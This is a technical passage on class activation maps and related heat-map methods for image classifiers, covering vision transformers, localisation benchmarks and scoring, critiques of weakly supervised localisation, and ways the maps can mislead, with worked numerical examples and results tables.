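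In a standard ViT, the entries of this map do not add up to the class score, because the model doesn't use these final patch vectors to calculate that score. The map can still look sensible because, as Ghiasi and colleagues found, the patch vectors also contain information about the class.

Grad-CAM produces an empty map here if it uses patch vectors from after the last attention step. The network processes each vector separately from that point on, so the patch vectors can no longer affect the class vector, and their gradient is exactly zero. The patch vectors therefore have to come from before that step. A common choice is the output of the first normalisation step in a block, just before attention, according to *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The user then leaves out the class vector, averages the gradient of each component over the patches, uses these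 averages to compute a weighted sum of the components for each patch, and arranges the sums in a grid.

Other choices lead to different maps. Wall and colleagues list six places in a transformer block from which researchers could take the values, including the attention weights themselves. They found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a related method to vision transformers, but most of these papers do not fully explain how. Two heat maps labelled "Grad-CAM" may therefore come from quite different calculations. To make a map reproducible, a paper should at least state the block and the step within it, the score it differentiates, and how it handles the class vector and the gradients.

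The positions also correspond less closely to places in the photograph than in a convolutional network, because attention can carry information from any patch to any other. Karjauv looked for positions outside the object's box where the local scores favoured the object's class. He found at least one in about 90% of photographs for two networks with attention, Swin and MaxViT, and in 35 to 55% for three convolutional networks. When he covered the object, the figure for the networks with attention fell to 36 to 38%, so much of the apparent evidence in the background had come from the object.

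Displaying the attention weights would show how strongly one vector draws on another, but the information it receives may have little effect on the class score. Eshghi and colleagues therefore prefer methods that trace the score back through the whole network. One such method, by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, uses a form of relevance propagation, as VITAL does for generated images, and accounts for both attention and the connections that bypass it. The propagation rules have to fit the architecture, so the method takes more work to apply than Grad-CAM.

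Some researchers instead train a transformer to produce better maps. TS-CAM (2021) combines a map from the patch vectors, which distinguishes between classes, with a map from attention, which covers more of the object but is the same for every class. MCTformer gives each class its own class vector, and the attention between that vector and the patches provides the map for that class. Prompt-CAM keeps an already trained transformer and learns additional input vectors for the classes. In all three cases, the map comes from the newly trained system, so it cannot explain a decision the original transformer has already made.

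## Turning the map into a box and scoring it

A class activation map gives every position in a photograph a value, but localisation benchmarks ask for a rectangle around the object. Zhou and colleagues get from the map to the rectangle in five steps:

1. Make the map for one class and enlarge it to the size of the photograph.
2. Keep only the positions with values above 20% of the map's maximum.
3. Find the connected regions among these positions and choose the largest.
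4. Draw the smallest rectangle that contains this region.
5. Repeat the procedure for each of the five highest-scoring classes.

Suppose the map's values along a line through a bird are 10 at the head, 6 at the neck, 3 at the breast, 3 at the back and 1 at the tail, followed by 0 for the sky and 4 for a branch. The threshold is 2, so the tail is excluded. The branch passes the threshold, but the third step discards it because it forms a separate, smaller region. The box runs from the head to the back.

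### When a box counts as correct

Benchmarks compare the box with one drawn by a person. The usual measure is the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. In the ILSVRC localisation task, a guess is correct only if it names the right class and its box has an IoU of at least 0.5. The top-5 localisation error is the share of photographs for which none of five guesses meets both conditions.

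This rule penalises maps that mark only the most distinctive part of an object. Suppose a bird's true box measures 100 by 80 pixels, and the program names the right species but draws a 40 by 40 pixel box around the head. The head box lies entirely inside the true one, so the IoU is 1,600/8,000 = 0.20. The guess counts as an error, as would a box that missed the bird entirely. A box inside the true one with the same proportions would need at least 71% of its width and height to pass.

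### Results on ImageNet

The table gives results for ILSVRC's validation photographs. The last column divides the share of photographs with a correct guess by the share with the right class among the five guesses. This ratio roughly separates how well a method draws boxes from how well it recognises objects.

| Method | Top-5 classification error | Top-5 localisation error | Correct box, if the class is right |
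|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, modified GoogLeNet | 13.2% | 43.0% | 66% |
| Same network with maximum pooling | 13.9% | 45.3% | 64% |
| CAM, modified VGG | 12.2% | 45.1% | 62% |
| CAM, original GoogLeNet | 11.3% | 49.3% | 57% |
| Gradient map, GoogLeNet | 11.3% | 50.6% | 56% |
| CAM, modified AlexNet | 26.3% | 52.2% | 65% |

The original GoogLeNet classifies better than the modified one, but its boxes are less accurate, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its coarser grid. The modified AlexNet has the highest localisation error in the table, mainly because it often gets the class wrong. When the class is right, its boxes are about as good as those of the modified GoogLeNet, though the photographs it classifies correctly may be easier ones. Average pooling has only a small advantage over maximum pooling.

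For the test photographs, Zhou and colleagues also tried dividing the five guesses differently, with a tight and a loose box for each of the two highest-scoring classes and one loose box for the third.

| Method | Training labels | Top-5 localisation error, test set |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Classes only | 46.4% |
| CAM, one box for each of five classes | Classes only | 42.9% |
| CAM, five boxes for three classes | Classes only | 37.1% |
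| AlexNet | Classes and boxes | 34.2% |
| OverFeat | Classes and boxes | 29.9% |
| GoogLeNet | Classes and boxes | 26.7% |

The paper's abstract calls the 37.1% remarkably close to AlexNet's 34.2%. But 5.8 points of the improvement come from the choice of boxes, with no change to the network or its maps. With one box per class, the gap to AlexNet is 8.7 points instead of 2.9. A second box size for a likely class evidently helps more than a guess at the fifth class. Zhou and colleagues kept the rule because it helped on the validation photographs, so box labels influenced the result even though the network never trained on them. AlexNet is also an older and weaker network, and GoogLeNet with box training is 10.4 points better than the best CAM result.

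### Results on birds

Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with a box around each bird. Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the pooled values of the modified GoogLeNet, and it identified the species with 63.0% accuracy. They then used the maps to draw a box around each bird, cropped the photographs to these boxes and trained a new classifier on the crops, which raised accuracy to 67.8%. Cropping to the dataset's own boxes raised it to 70.5%, so the crops based on the maps gave nearly two thirds of that improvement.

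Only 41.0% of the boxes had an IoU of at least 0.5, compared with 5.5% by chance. A crop can evidently be useful even if many boxes fail the official test, probably because a box around the head still contains much of what distinguishes a species.

### Training networks to look at the whole object

A classifier only has to tell classes apart, so once it recognises a monkey by its head, it gains little by responding to the body. *CREAM* (2022) points out that the map's values on less distinctive parts of the object can therefore be indistinguishable from those on the background. No threshold will then keep the body and remove the background.

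Several methods published between 2017 and 2019 changed the training so that the network would have to use more of the object:

- Hide-and-Seek covers random squares of each training photograph. If the head is hidden, the network has to recognise the animal by something else.
- ACoL adds a second classifier to the network and erases the feature-map regions on which the first one relies most, so the second has to learn from the rest.
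- ADL also erases the most active regions of the feature maps during training, but it needs no second classifier.
- SPG turns the network's own activations into masks of probable object, probable background and uncertain areas, and uses these as additional training targets.
- CutMix pastes a patch of one training photograph into another and mixes their labels.

By 2019, these methods seemed to have made good progress. The best reported top-1 localisation accuracy, which allows only one guess, had risen from CAM's 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet, and from 49.4% to 62.3% on the birds.

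### Why image labels alone are not enough

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) questioned this progress in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*. They first argued on theoretical grounds that image labels alone may not determine where an object ends.

Suppose a program scores each patch of a photograph by the probability that a picture containing such a patch is labelled "duck". In the training data, 70% of the patches that show water come from duck pictures. Only 40% of those that show webbed feet do, and the rest come from pictures of geese. Even if the program's estimates are exact, it will score the water at 0.7 and the feet at 0.4. No threshold will then give the outline of the duck, because 0.5 keeps the water and removes the feet, 0.3 keeps both, and 0.8 removes both.

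Choe and colleagues prove the general rule that a threshold can separate the object from the background only if every part of the object is at least as strongly associated with the class as every part of the background. One remedy is to add pictures of water without ducks, which lowers the score for water. Another is to add duck pictures that show feet.

They conclude that no weakly supervised method can succeed when this condition fails. The proof covers less than that, because it assumes the program scores each patch only by its association with the class. A program could also use the fact that the feet are attached to the duck, or that a clear edge separates the duck from the water. Some later methods use such information.

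Their practical objection doesn't depend on the proof. All the methods have settings, such as the size of the hidden squares or the threshold for the box. Choe and colleagues found that the developers had often chosen these settings by looking at example boxes or at results on the test set. This uses location labels indirectly, and to a different extent for each method.

### Scoring without a fixed threshold

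The threshold can make one map seem better than another when both contain the same information. Suppose a map has the values 1 on an animal's head, 0.1 on its body and 0.02 in the background. A threshold of 20% keeps only the head. Taking the square root of every value gives 1, 0.32 and 0.14, so the same threshold keeps the whole animal. Lowering the threshold to 4% on the original map gives the same box.

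In practice, Choe and colleagues similarly found that Hide-and-Seek and ACoL spread the high values over more of the object, but that their boxes were hardly better than CAM's when each method used its best threshold. They therefore proposed measures that do not depend on one fixed threshold. All of them use the map for the correct class, a condition known as "GT-known" (GT stands for ground truth), so classification errors do not affect the scores.

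For datasets with boxes, their measure is MaxBoxAcc:

MaxBoxAcc = max_τ BoxAcc(τ)

BoxAcc(τ) is the share of photographs whose box has an IoU of at least 0.5 when the threshold is τ. The same τ applies to all photographs, and the final score is the highest BoxAcc(τ) across all values of τ. A later version, MaxBoxAccV2, averages the results for IoU limits of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and considers all connected regions instead of only the largest.

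For datasets with exact outlines, they use pixel average precision (PxAP). At each threshold, precision is the share of the kept pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that are kept. If an object has 100 pixels and the threshold keeps 60, of which 48 are on the object, precision is 0.80 and recall is 0.48. PxAP is the area under the precision-recall curve across all thresholds.

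### What remained of the progress

Choe and colleagues then chose each method's settings using the same number of photographs with location labels, ten per class for ImageNet and about five per class for the birds. They tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method, network and dataset, and used separate photographs for the final test. The third dataset, a selection of 100 classes from OpenImages, was new to the field, so nobody had yet adjusted a method to it.

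The table shows averages over three networks. For the five later methods, it gives the difference from CAM in percentage points.

| Method | ImageNet, MaxBoxAcc | Birds, MaxBoxAcc | OpenImages, PxAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5% | 68.8% | 59.1% |
| Hide-and-Seek | −0.1 | +1.9 | −1.3 |
| ACoL | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| SPG | 0.0 | −2.8 | −0.5 |
| ADL | −1.4 | +2.0 | −0.9 |
| CutMix | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
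| Centred blob, no network | 52.5% | 59.7% | 45.8% |
| Training on the location labels | 66.3% | 92.0% | 68.7% |

No method improved on CAM for all three datasets, and the best average gain was 0.2 points. The later methods were also harder to use. For instance, training ACoL on the bird dataset failed in 43% of attempts. CAM was among the methods least sensitive to its settings, so Choe and colleagues recommend it when no location labels are available.

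The blob in the second-last row is the same for every photograph, with values that are highest in the middle and fall off evenly in all directions. With the best threshold, it gives a centred box with an IoU of at least 0.5 for more than half of the ImageNet photographs, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. Zhou and colleagues' 41.0% on birds is far above the chance level of 5.5%, but that level is too low a baseline, since a box in the middle of the picture reaches 59.7% on the same collection. The box does have an advantage, because its size was chosen using the test labels, while Zhou and colleagues used a fixed threshold and a network that they had not retrained on birds.

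For the last row, Choe and colleagues trained a simple network directly on the photographs that the other methods had used only for choosing settings. It beat CAM on all three datasets, needing one or two labelled photographs per class on the birds and OpenImages and eight to ten on ImageNet. The bird result is less surprising given that one photograph for each of 200 species makes 200 examples of a bird. But the comparison shows that a few location labels may be better used for training than for tuning a weakly supervised method.

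### Replies to the criticism

*On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) accepts both main points. It treats a small set of location labels as necessary to the task and adds that training on these labels alone requires strictly less data than a weakly supervised method, which also needs image labels.

Kim (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, argues instead that many methods did worse than they could have because of how researchers rescaled the maps before applying the threshold. Choe and colleagues always set the lowest value in a map to 0 and the highest to 1. Suppose two maps both have a maximum of 10, but one has a minimum of −5 and the other a minimum of 0. After rescaling, a threshold of 0.2 corresponds to −2 in the first map and 2 in the second. MaxBoxAcc uses the best threshold, but that threshold is the same for all photographs, so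 it cannot fully make up for these differences in rescaling.

A further objection is that the new measure is too generous. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) notes that MaxBoxAcc uses the true boxes to find the best threshold. It also gives no credit for near misses, so IoUs of 0.499 and 0.01 both count as failures. SAT, a transformer-based method, has a MaxBoxAcc of 92.1% on the birds but an average IoU of only 73.1%. These figures measure different things, so both can be right. If every box had an IoU of 0.73, MaxBoxAcc would be 100%. The better argument for reporting average IoU is that it can still show improvement after nearly all boxes have passed 0.5. The paper largely agrees with Choe and colleagues about progress, putting the improvement since 2016 at about 6% in MaxBoxAcc and 4.9% in IoU.

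### Three reasons why the box is too small

Most researchers tried to make the network respond to more of the object. Bae, Noh and Kim (2020) argued in *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* that the feature maps already contain much of the missing information, and that CAM loses it at three points between the feature maps and the box.

**Pooling.** Average pooling divides every channel's total by the same number of positions, however small the active area is. In one of their examples, a channel for a bird's head and a channel for its body both have a maximum of around 60, but the head is smaller, so the pooled values are 2.5 and 9.9. The two channels are equally useful for recognising the bird, and the network compensates by learning a weight of 0.04 for the head and 0.01 for the body. Their contributions to the class score are then almost equal,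 at 0.100 and 0.099. In the map, however, the weights multiply the original activations, so the head reaches about 2.4 and the body only 0.6. A threshold of 20% of the map's maximum is 0.48, and the body passes it only where its channel is above 48, which is 80% of that channel's maximum.

Bae and colleagues replace average pooling with thresholded average pooling, which averages only the positions in each channel whose activation is above a certain share of that channel's maximum, such as 10%. A small active area no longer lowers the pooled value. This change requires retraining the network.

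**Negative weights.** A channel with a negative weight for "dog" may still be active on a dog, although it should be active only where there is no dog. For example, a channel that responds to a cat's body may also respond to a dog's, since the two look alike. Bae and colleagues measured how much of the activation lay inside the true boxes and found almost identical distributions for channels with positive and negative weights, both on ImageNet and on the birds.

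Suppose the positive channels add 4 at the dog's body, the negative channels subtract 3, and the head has a value of 10. The body's value is then 1, below the threshold of 2. Setting all negative weights to zero raises it to 4, which is above the threshold. Grad-CAM's ReLU would not help here, because it acts after the addition, when the body's value is already 1.

The threshold depends on the highest value in the map, which often lies in a small area where many channels overlap. Suppose a map has 100 positions: 5 on the head with a value of 20, 30 on the body with a value of 3, and 65 in the background with a value of 0.5. A threshold of 20% of the maximum is 4, which removes the body. If the head had a value of 10, the threshold would be 2 and the body would stay, even though its values are the same.

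Bae and colleagues set the threshold at 35% of the 90th percentile, the value that 90% of the positions do not exceed. In this example, the 90th percentile is 3, so the threshold is 1.05 whether the head has a value of 10 or 20. This rule works poorly for small objects. If the whole bird covered only 5 positions, the 90th percentile would be 0.5 and the threshold 0.175, so the box would fill the picture.

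They tested the changes with VGG-16. The table gives the share of photographs with a correct box for the known class.

| Change to CAM | Retraining needed | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.7% | 59.7% |
| Thresholded pooling | Yes | 64.1% | 62.4% |
| No negative weights | No | 64.3% | 60.4% |
| Percentile threshold | No | 65.9% | 62.1% |
| No negative weights and percentile threshold | No | 76.4% | 62.8% |
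| All three | Yes | 80.7% | 62.7% |

The gain is 27 points for birds but only 3 for ImageNet. Bae and colleagues suggest that the original maps are particularly narrow for birds because bird species differ mainly in small details. They add that many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so channels with negative weights are more often active on an object of another class, where it is correct to subtract them.

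Some of the gain on birds probably comes from the fixed threshold in the first row. Choe and colleagues measured 71.1% for unchanged CAM with VGG at its best threshold, although their training differed in detail. On OpenImages, where PxAP removes the effect of the threshold, the three changes together added 1.5 to 2.9 points, depending on the network. This gain is modest, but larger than any method achieved in Choe and colleagues' comparison.

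*LID 2020* (2020) reports that a team from Seoul National University using the same three changes took first place in one track of a 2020 competition and second in another. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) found that removing negative weights generally improved boxes from both CAM and Grad-CAM, in a network with an additional output branch. However, thresholded pooling and removing negative weights each mean that the map's values no longer add up to the class score, so a map that gives better boxes may be a worse explanation. The percentile threshold changes only the box, not the map.

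### Region-CAM: spreading the evidence over similar regions

Cai and Abhayaratne (2025), in *Region-CAM*, use the earlier layers to find the edges of objects. Their method works on an existing network without retraining:

1. Calculate the gradient of the class score with respect to the feature maps in several layers.
2. In each layer, add up the positive gradients over the channels at every position, and combine the results into one map.
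3. Group the positions in a layer into clusters with similar features.
4. Replace each value in the map with the average of its cluster. Repeat this with the clusters of earlier and earlier layers, whose edges follow the object more closely.

If a cluster covers a dog's fur and the map has the values 9, 1, 1 and 1 there, all four become 3, so the whole coat either passes the threshold or fails it. But a cluster may include part of the background, especially if there are too few. In a related test of outlining objects in PASCAL VOC photographs, the maps reached an average IoU of 60.1% with ten clusters, 58.3% with five and 58.2% with 25. CAM reached 46.5%.

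Region-CAM's top-1 localisation accuracy on ImageNet was 51.7% with VGG-16 and a threshold of 35%. Without the averaging in step 4, it was 43.1%, slightly below Grad-CAM's 43.6%, so the improvement comes from the clusters.

Cai and Abhayaratne also averaged the accuracy over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Region-CAM again came first, with 35.5%. LayerCAM, an earlier method that combines several layers, had beaten Grad-CAM++ at the best thresholds, with 47.2% against 45.4%, but its average was lower, at 27.3% against 28.9%. So the order of two methods can still depend on how researchers treat the threshold.

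### Large pretrained networks, and which scores one can compare

Some recent methods start from large networks trained without class labels or on far more images than ImageNet contains. *TriLite* (2026) builds on DINO and DINOv2, which learn from unlabelled images. Its DINO version has a top-1 localisation accuracy of 58.4% on ImageNet and 76.3% on the birds. The DINOv2 version is the best on ImageNet, and its improvement over the previous leader, GenPromp, is mostly in the boxes. It leads by 2.9 points when the class is known, but by only 0.3 points when the method also has to name the class.

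The following ImageNet scores use the same basic rule, an IoU of at least 0.5 with one box per class. They are accuracies, so the 57.2% error that Zhou and colleagues report for VGG appears as 42.8%.

| Method | Network | Top-1 | Top-5 | Class known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | VGG-16 | 42.8% | 54.9% | 59.0% |
| Bae and colleagues, all three changes | VGG-16 | 45.4% | – | 62.7% |
| LayerCAM | VGG-16 | 47.2% | 58.7% | – |
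| Region-CAM | VGG-16 | 51.7% | 64.3% | – |
| TriLite | DINO | 58.4% | 69.7% | 73.2% |

The first four rows are the most comparable because they use the same type of network, though with different weights and modifications. The classifiers were right for 66.6% of photographs with CAM, 67.2% with Bae and colleagues' method and 70.0% with Region-CAM. Of the correctly classified photographs, 64%, 68% and 74% also had a correct box, so better classification accounts for only part of the gain. The last row changes both the method and the network, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

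Other published figures do not belong in this table because they use different protocols. Zhou and colleagues' 37.1% comes from five boxes for three classes, and MaxBoxAcc uses the true boxes to choose the threshold. MaxBoxAccV2 averages over three IoU limits. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) still uses it for birds, with Choe and colleagues' code. Eshghi and colleagues also decline to rank scores from different protocols together.

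The training data of the pretrained network matters too. CLIP and DINO were trained without location labels, but the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which some methods use to refine their maps, was trained on more than a billion object outlines. Cai and Abhayaratne therefore object to combining SAM with methods presented as needing only image-level labels. For DINO and CLIP, a fair test would repeat Choe and colleagues' comparison with two versions of the same pretrained network, one trained on image labels and the other trained directly on a few boxes per class.

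## What a class activation map can hide or get wrong

In a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, the cells of a class activation map add up exactly to the class score. Zhou and colleagues also claim that their method "can highlight exactly which regions of an image are important for discrimination". This stronger claim doesn't follow from the sum, because the sum is over activations in the last convolutional layer, and many layers lie between those activations and the pixels.

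A class activation map can highlight the wrong pixel even when its values add up to the class score. Suppose an image is a row of five pixels with the values 0, 0, 6, 0 and 0, and a network has one feature map, in which each value is copied from the pixel to its left. The feature map is then 0, 0, 0, 6 and 0. With a class weight of 1, the score is 6, and the class activation map assigns all of it to the fourth position. But the fourth pixel is already black, so blacking it out would change nothing. Blacking out the third pixel would lower the score to 0.

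### Evidence that comes from somewhere else

A class activation map can show evidence in the wrong place because each cell's value can depend on a large area of the photograph, called its receptive field. In Zhou and colleagues' modified AlexNet, neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart, so enlarging the map places each value on a patch of roughly 16 by 16 pixels, or 0.5% of the photograph. But the value can depend on a square 195 pixels wide. For a central cell, that square covers 74% of the photograph. Pixels near the centre of the square usually have the most influence, so the enlarged map is often roughly right, though a high value on the lawn beside a dog may still come from the dog.

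Covering the pixels beneath a cell with a value of 3 would not necessarily lower the score by 3. Covering them changes every activation whose receptive field includes any of them, and the layers between the pixels and the map are not linear. For example, hiding one eye could remove the response to a whole face.

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) made the displacement measurable by training a variant of VGG-16 on ImageNet with a last feature grid of 14 by 14 positions. They fixed at zero all weights from the bottom nine rows of this grid to the next layer. The network could then use only the top five rows, but their receptive fields extend much further down the photograph, so only the bottom 54 of its 224 rows of pixels had no effect on the scores.

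HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient, correctly gave the nine unused rows a value of zero. After the map was enlarged, these rows left 61% of the picture blank, although only 24% of it had no effect on the score. Pixels in the other 37% could change the score, but they appear irrelevant when someone reads the map of activations as a map of pixels.

### Highlighting a region with no effect

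The other heat maps that Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested had the opposite fault of highlighting the part of the picture that the network could not use. The network was otherwise fairly normal, with a top-5 accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 90.4% for a version without the fixed zeros.

The researchers made two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the unused strip at the bottom. They made one set by joining parts of two photographs and the other with an image generator. They then took the square root of the sum of the squared map values in the strip and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. A uniform map would score 49% on this measure.

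| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

All the methods except HiResCAM give each feature map a single weight, so a positive weight for fur in the top rows also applies to fur in the bottom rows.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that this happens in a simple network with random weights and the same kind of mask. If the network has more than 20 filters, the average Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the picture isn't black, including the part with no effect. This is largely because Grad-CAM ends with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Positive and negative values are equally likely before that step, so the average afterwards is positive.

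The original class activation map does not have this fault, because global average pooling gives every position the same weight and so cannot ignore the bottom rows. Few ordinary networks with fully connected layers ignore a whole strip, so the experiment is an extreme case. It is still useful, because any value above zero in the strip is known to be wrong.

### Different maps from identical predictions

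Even when every value is in the right place, its size and sign may be partly arbitrary. Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same amount to all of them changes no probability. One can therefore add the same vector v to the weights of every class:

w′_k^c = w_k^c + v_k

Every class score rises by Σ_k v_k·F_k, which is the same for all classes, and the probabilities stay as they were. But every map changes by a spatial pattern:

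M′_c(x,y) = M_c(x,y) + Σ_k v_k·f_k(x,y)

In the earlier example, channel 1 has the value 4 at a dog's face and channel 2 has the values 1 and 3 at two wheels. The weights are (1, −0.5) for "pomeranian" and (0.2, 1) for "mountain bike". The table shows what happens when v is (0, 1), with each map's values in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right.

| | Original weights | After adding (0, 1) |
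|---|---|---|
| Map for "pomeranian" | 4, 0, −0.5, −1.5 | 4, 0, 0.5, 1.5 |
| Score for "pomeranian" | 2 | 6 |
| Map for "mountain bike" | 0.8, 0, 1, 3 | 0.8, 0, 2, 6 |
| Score for "mountain bike" | 4.8 | 8.8 |
| Lead of "mountain bike" | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Both networks give "mountain bike" a probability of 94%, and their probabilities would match for every other photograph too. Yet in the maps for "pomeranian", the wheels have a negative value in one network and a positive value in the other. With v = (−1, −1), the map for "mountain bike" becomes −3.2, 0, 0, 0. If a program then removes the negative values, the map for the most probable class is empty.

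*Beyond Softmax* calls these two effects distortions of size and of sign. In *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) argue that a good explanation should be the same for any two networks that compute the same function. They consider the simpler case of adding one constant to every position. Rescaling each map from its lowest to its highest value removes that constant, but not a pattern like the one above. In the example, the bottom-right cell of the "pomeranian" map goes from the lowest value to the second highest.

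How much this matters in practice depends on training. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative for the weight w_k^c is (P_c − y_c)·F_k, where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Both P_c and y_c add up to 1 over the classes, so the derivatives add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves a channel's average weight over all classes at its random starting value. Many training procedures also penalise large weights, which shrinks this average towards zero. This penalty, rather than the predictions, probably makes an ordinary network's maps less arbitrary than the example suggests. Someone who controls a network can also exploit the freedom to change these averages. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows an altered network whose heat maps are badly distorted although its predictions stay the same.

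### Mapping a difference instead of a score

The simplest remedy is to subtract one class's map from another's, as Finer-CAM does. The shared vector appears in both and cancels out:

M_B(x,y) − M_A(x,y) = Σ_k (w_k^B − w_k^A)·f_k(x,y)

Both sets of weights in the table therefore give the same difference map for "mountain bike" minus "pomeranian". The map sums to 2.8, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it divides up a quantity that the predictions determine.

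The difference between two classes' maps depends on the second class. "Pomeranian" may score higher than another dog breed because of the shape of the muzzle, while the whole dog may contribute to its higher score over "mountain bike". The subtraction has to come before any rescaling, because dividing the two maps by different maxima would stop the shared part from cancelling.

If there is no obvious second class, the class can be compared with the average of all classes. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proposes subtracting each channel's average weight over all classes, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. A channel that contributes equally to every class then gets a weight of zero. In the example, the average weights are (0.6, 0.25), so "pomeranian" gets (0.4, −0.75). Adding (0, 1) to every class's weights beforehand does not change this result.

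Other remedies change the network. *Beyond Softmax* adds a second output branch that makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, using a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−S_c)), which does change when all scores rise together. The map comes from this branch, so it explains this branch rather than the original one, which still determines the predicted class. With ResNet-50, keeping only the highlighted parts of bird photographs reduced the network's confidence by 13.9% on average, compared with 44.2% for ordinary maps. But with VGG-16 and photographs of cars, the loss of confidence was greater with the new maps (43.6%) than with ordinary ones (31.5%). The measure also favours broad maps, since highlighting the whole photograph would not reduce confidence.

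Kim and colleagues instead build the location into the classifier. One branch estimates the probability h_z that the decisive evidence is at position z, and another estimates the probability g_yz of class y if the evidence is there. The map consists of the products g_yz·h_z, which add up to the class probability. If two positions have h values of 0.8 and 0.2 and g values of 0.9 and 0.3, the map's values are 0.72 and 0.06, and the class probability is 0.78. Softmax is applied at each position before the addition, so adding the same constant to every class's score at a position does not change the map. On pairs of bird species that differ only in known parts of the body, the method located these parts better than class activation maps did. It requires retraining and makes the classifier less accurate.

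Programs usually stretch every map to the same colour range, so a class whose highest value is 0.2 gets as red a spot as one whose highest value is 20. Almost any class therefore has a region that looks important, even "toaster" for a photograph of a dog. *CAPE* (2024) points out that maps rescaled separately are not comparable across classes. Dividing all the maps by one common maximum makes them comparable, but the colours still show only relative importance.

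### Treating every cell as a prediction

Karjauv labels each cell with its highest-scoring class instead of mapping one chosen class. He describes global average pooling as a form of multiple-instance learning, in which a program learns from bags of examples with one label per bag. The photograph is the bag, its cells are the examples, and the average of their scores decides the prediction.

He tested five pretrained classifiers on ImageNet's validation photographs. All five use global average pooling and have a 7 by 7 grid of cells, which he divided into object and background using the official bounding boxes.

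| Network | Photographs classified correctly | Object cells with the right class | Right class in at least one background cell | The same with the object covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 78.4% | 44.0% | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 33.7% | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 83.7% | 58.3% | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Swin | 83.1% | 75.2% | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT | 84.7% | 77.3% | 90.3% | 37.9% |

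ResNet-50 classifies 80.3% of the photographs correctly, but only a third of the cells inside the object's bounding box give the right class. Some of these cells contain no part of the object, because the corners of the box can contain only background. Covering everything outside the box hardly changes the figures in the third column, so the predictions in these cells depend little on the background outside the box.

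Swin and MaxViT have the most accurate object cells, but this does not show that they locate objects more precisely, because attention also spreads evidence of the object into the background.

At least one object cell gives the right class in 94 to 95% of photographs. This measure is lenient because it can be high even when individual cells are nearly always wrong. For example, if an object covers 20 cells and each has an independent 5% chance of giving the right class, at least one will do so 64% of the time, though real cells are not independent.

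The same leniency affects the results on ImageNet-A, the collection of difficult photographs. A fairer comparison would let the whole-image classifier predict several classes too, as the grid does.

| Network | Right on first guess | Right in five guesses | Right in at least one cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 3.8% | 16.6% | 30.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.2% | 24.8% | 38.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 17.9% | 43.9% | 51.9% |
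| Swin | 18.0% | 42.9% | 51.1% |
| MaxViT | 23.3% | 49.2% | 56.9% |

MaxViT is 34 points behind its grid with one guess but only 8 points behind with five, even though the grid may still include more than five classes. On the ordinary validation photographs, five guesses do slightly better than the grid for all five networks. So averaging hides some correct evidence, but much less than a comparison of the first and last columns suggests.

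A photograph with the object covered counts if just one of its 49 cells is for the object's class, so these figures do not show that the networks still classified the photographs correctly. For some classes, though, the surroundings alone were nearly always enough to produce such a cell. With the ball covered, Swin still had a background cell for "basketball" in 96% of cases, and these cells often lay on the players and the court.

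The cover itself can distort this test. In one photograph, ResNet-50 labelled the cells on a web "spider web". When Karjauv covered the spider, some of those labels changed to "garden spider". He then used an image generator to remove the spider without a cover, and the labels returned to "spider web". Placing the same cover on this spiderless picture changed them back to "garden spider", whatever the cover's colour. This is only one photograph, but in it the cover alone was enough to change the labels.

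A grid also misses evidence that depends on combining several cells. Karjauv trained a ResNet-18 with three layers after pooling instead of one. Accuracy was higher with three layers (71.4% against 70.5%), but the share of object cells with the right class fell from 52.8% to 16.3%. He suggests that the extra layers combine clues from different places, such as an ear in one cell and a tail in another, while a single cell has only some of them.

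### What happens when the network is random

A heat map that explains what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the resulting heat maps with the originals. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing useful about the classes, so its maps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

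Grad-CAM's maps and plain gradients changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes back only positive signals, gave almost the same pictures even when all the weights were random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation to get finer detail. Adebayo and colleagues found that these pictures closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. A viewer can easily mistake the outline of a bird for an explanation of why the network recognised it.

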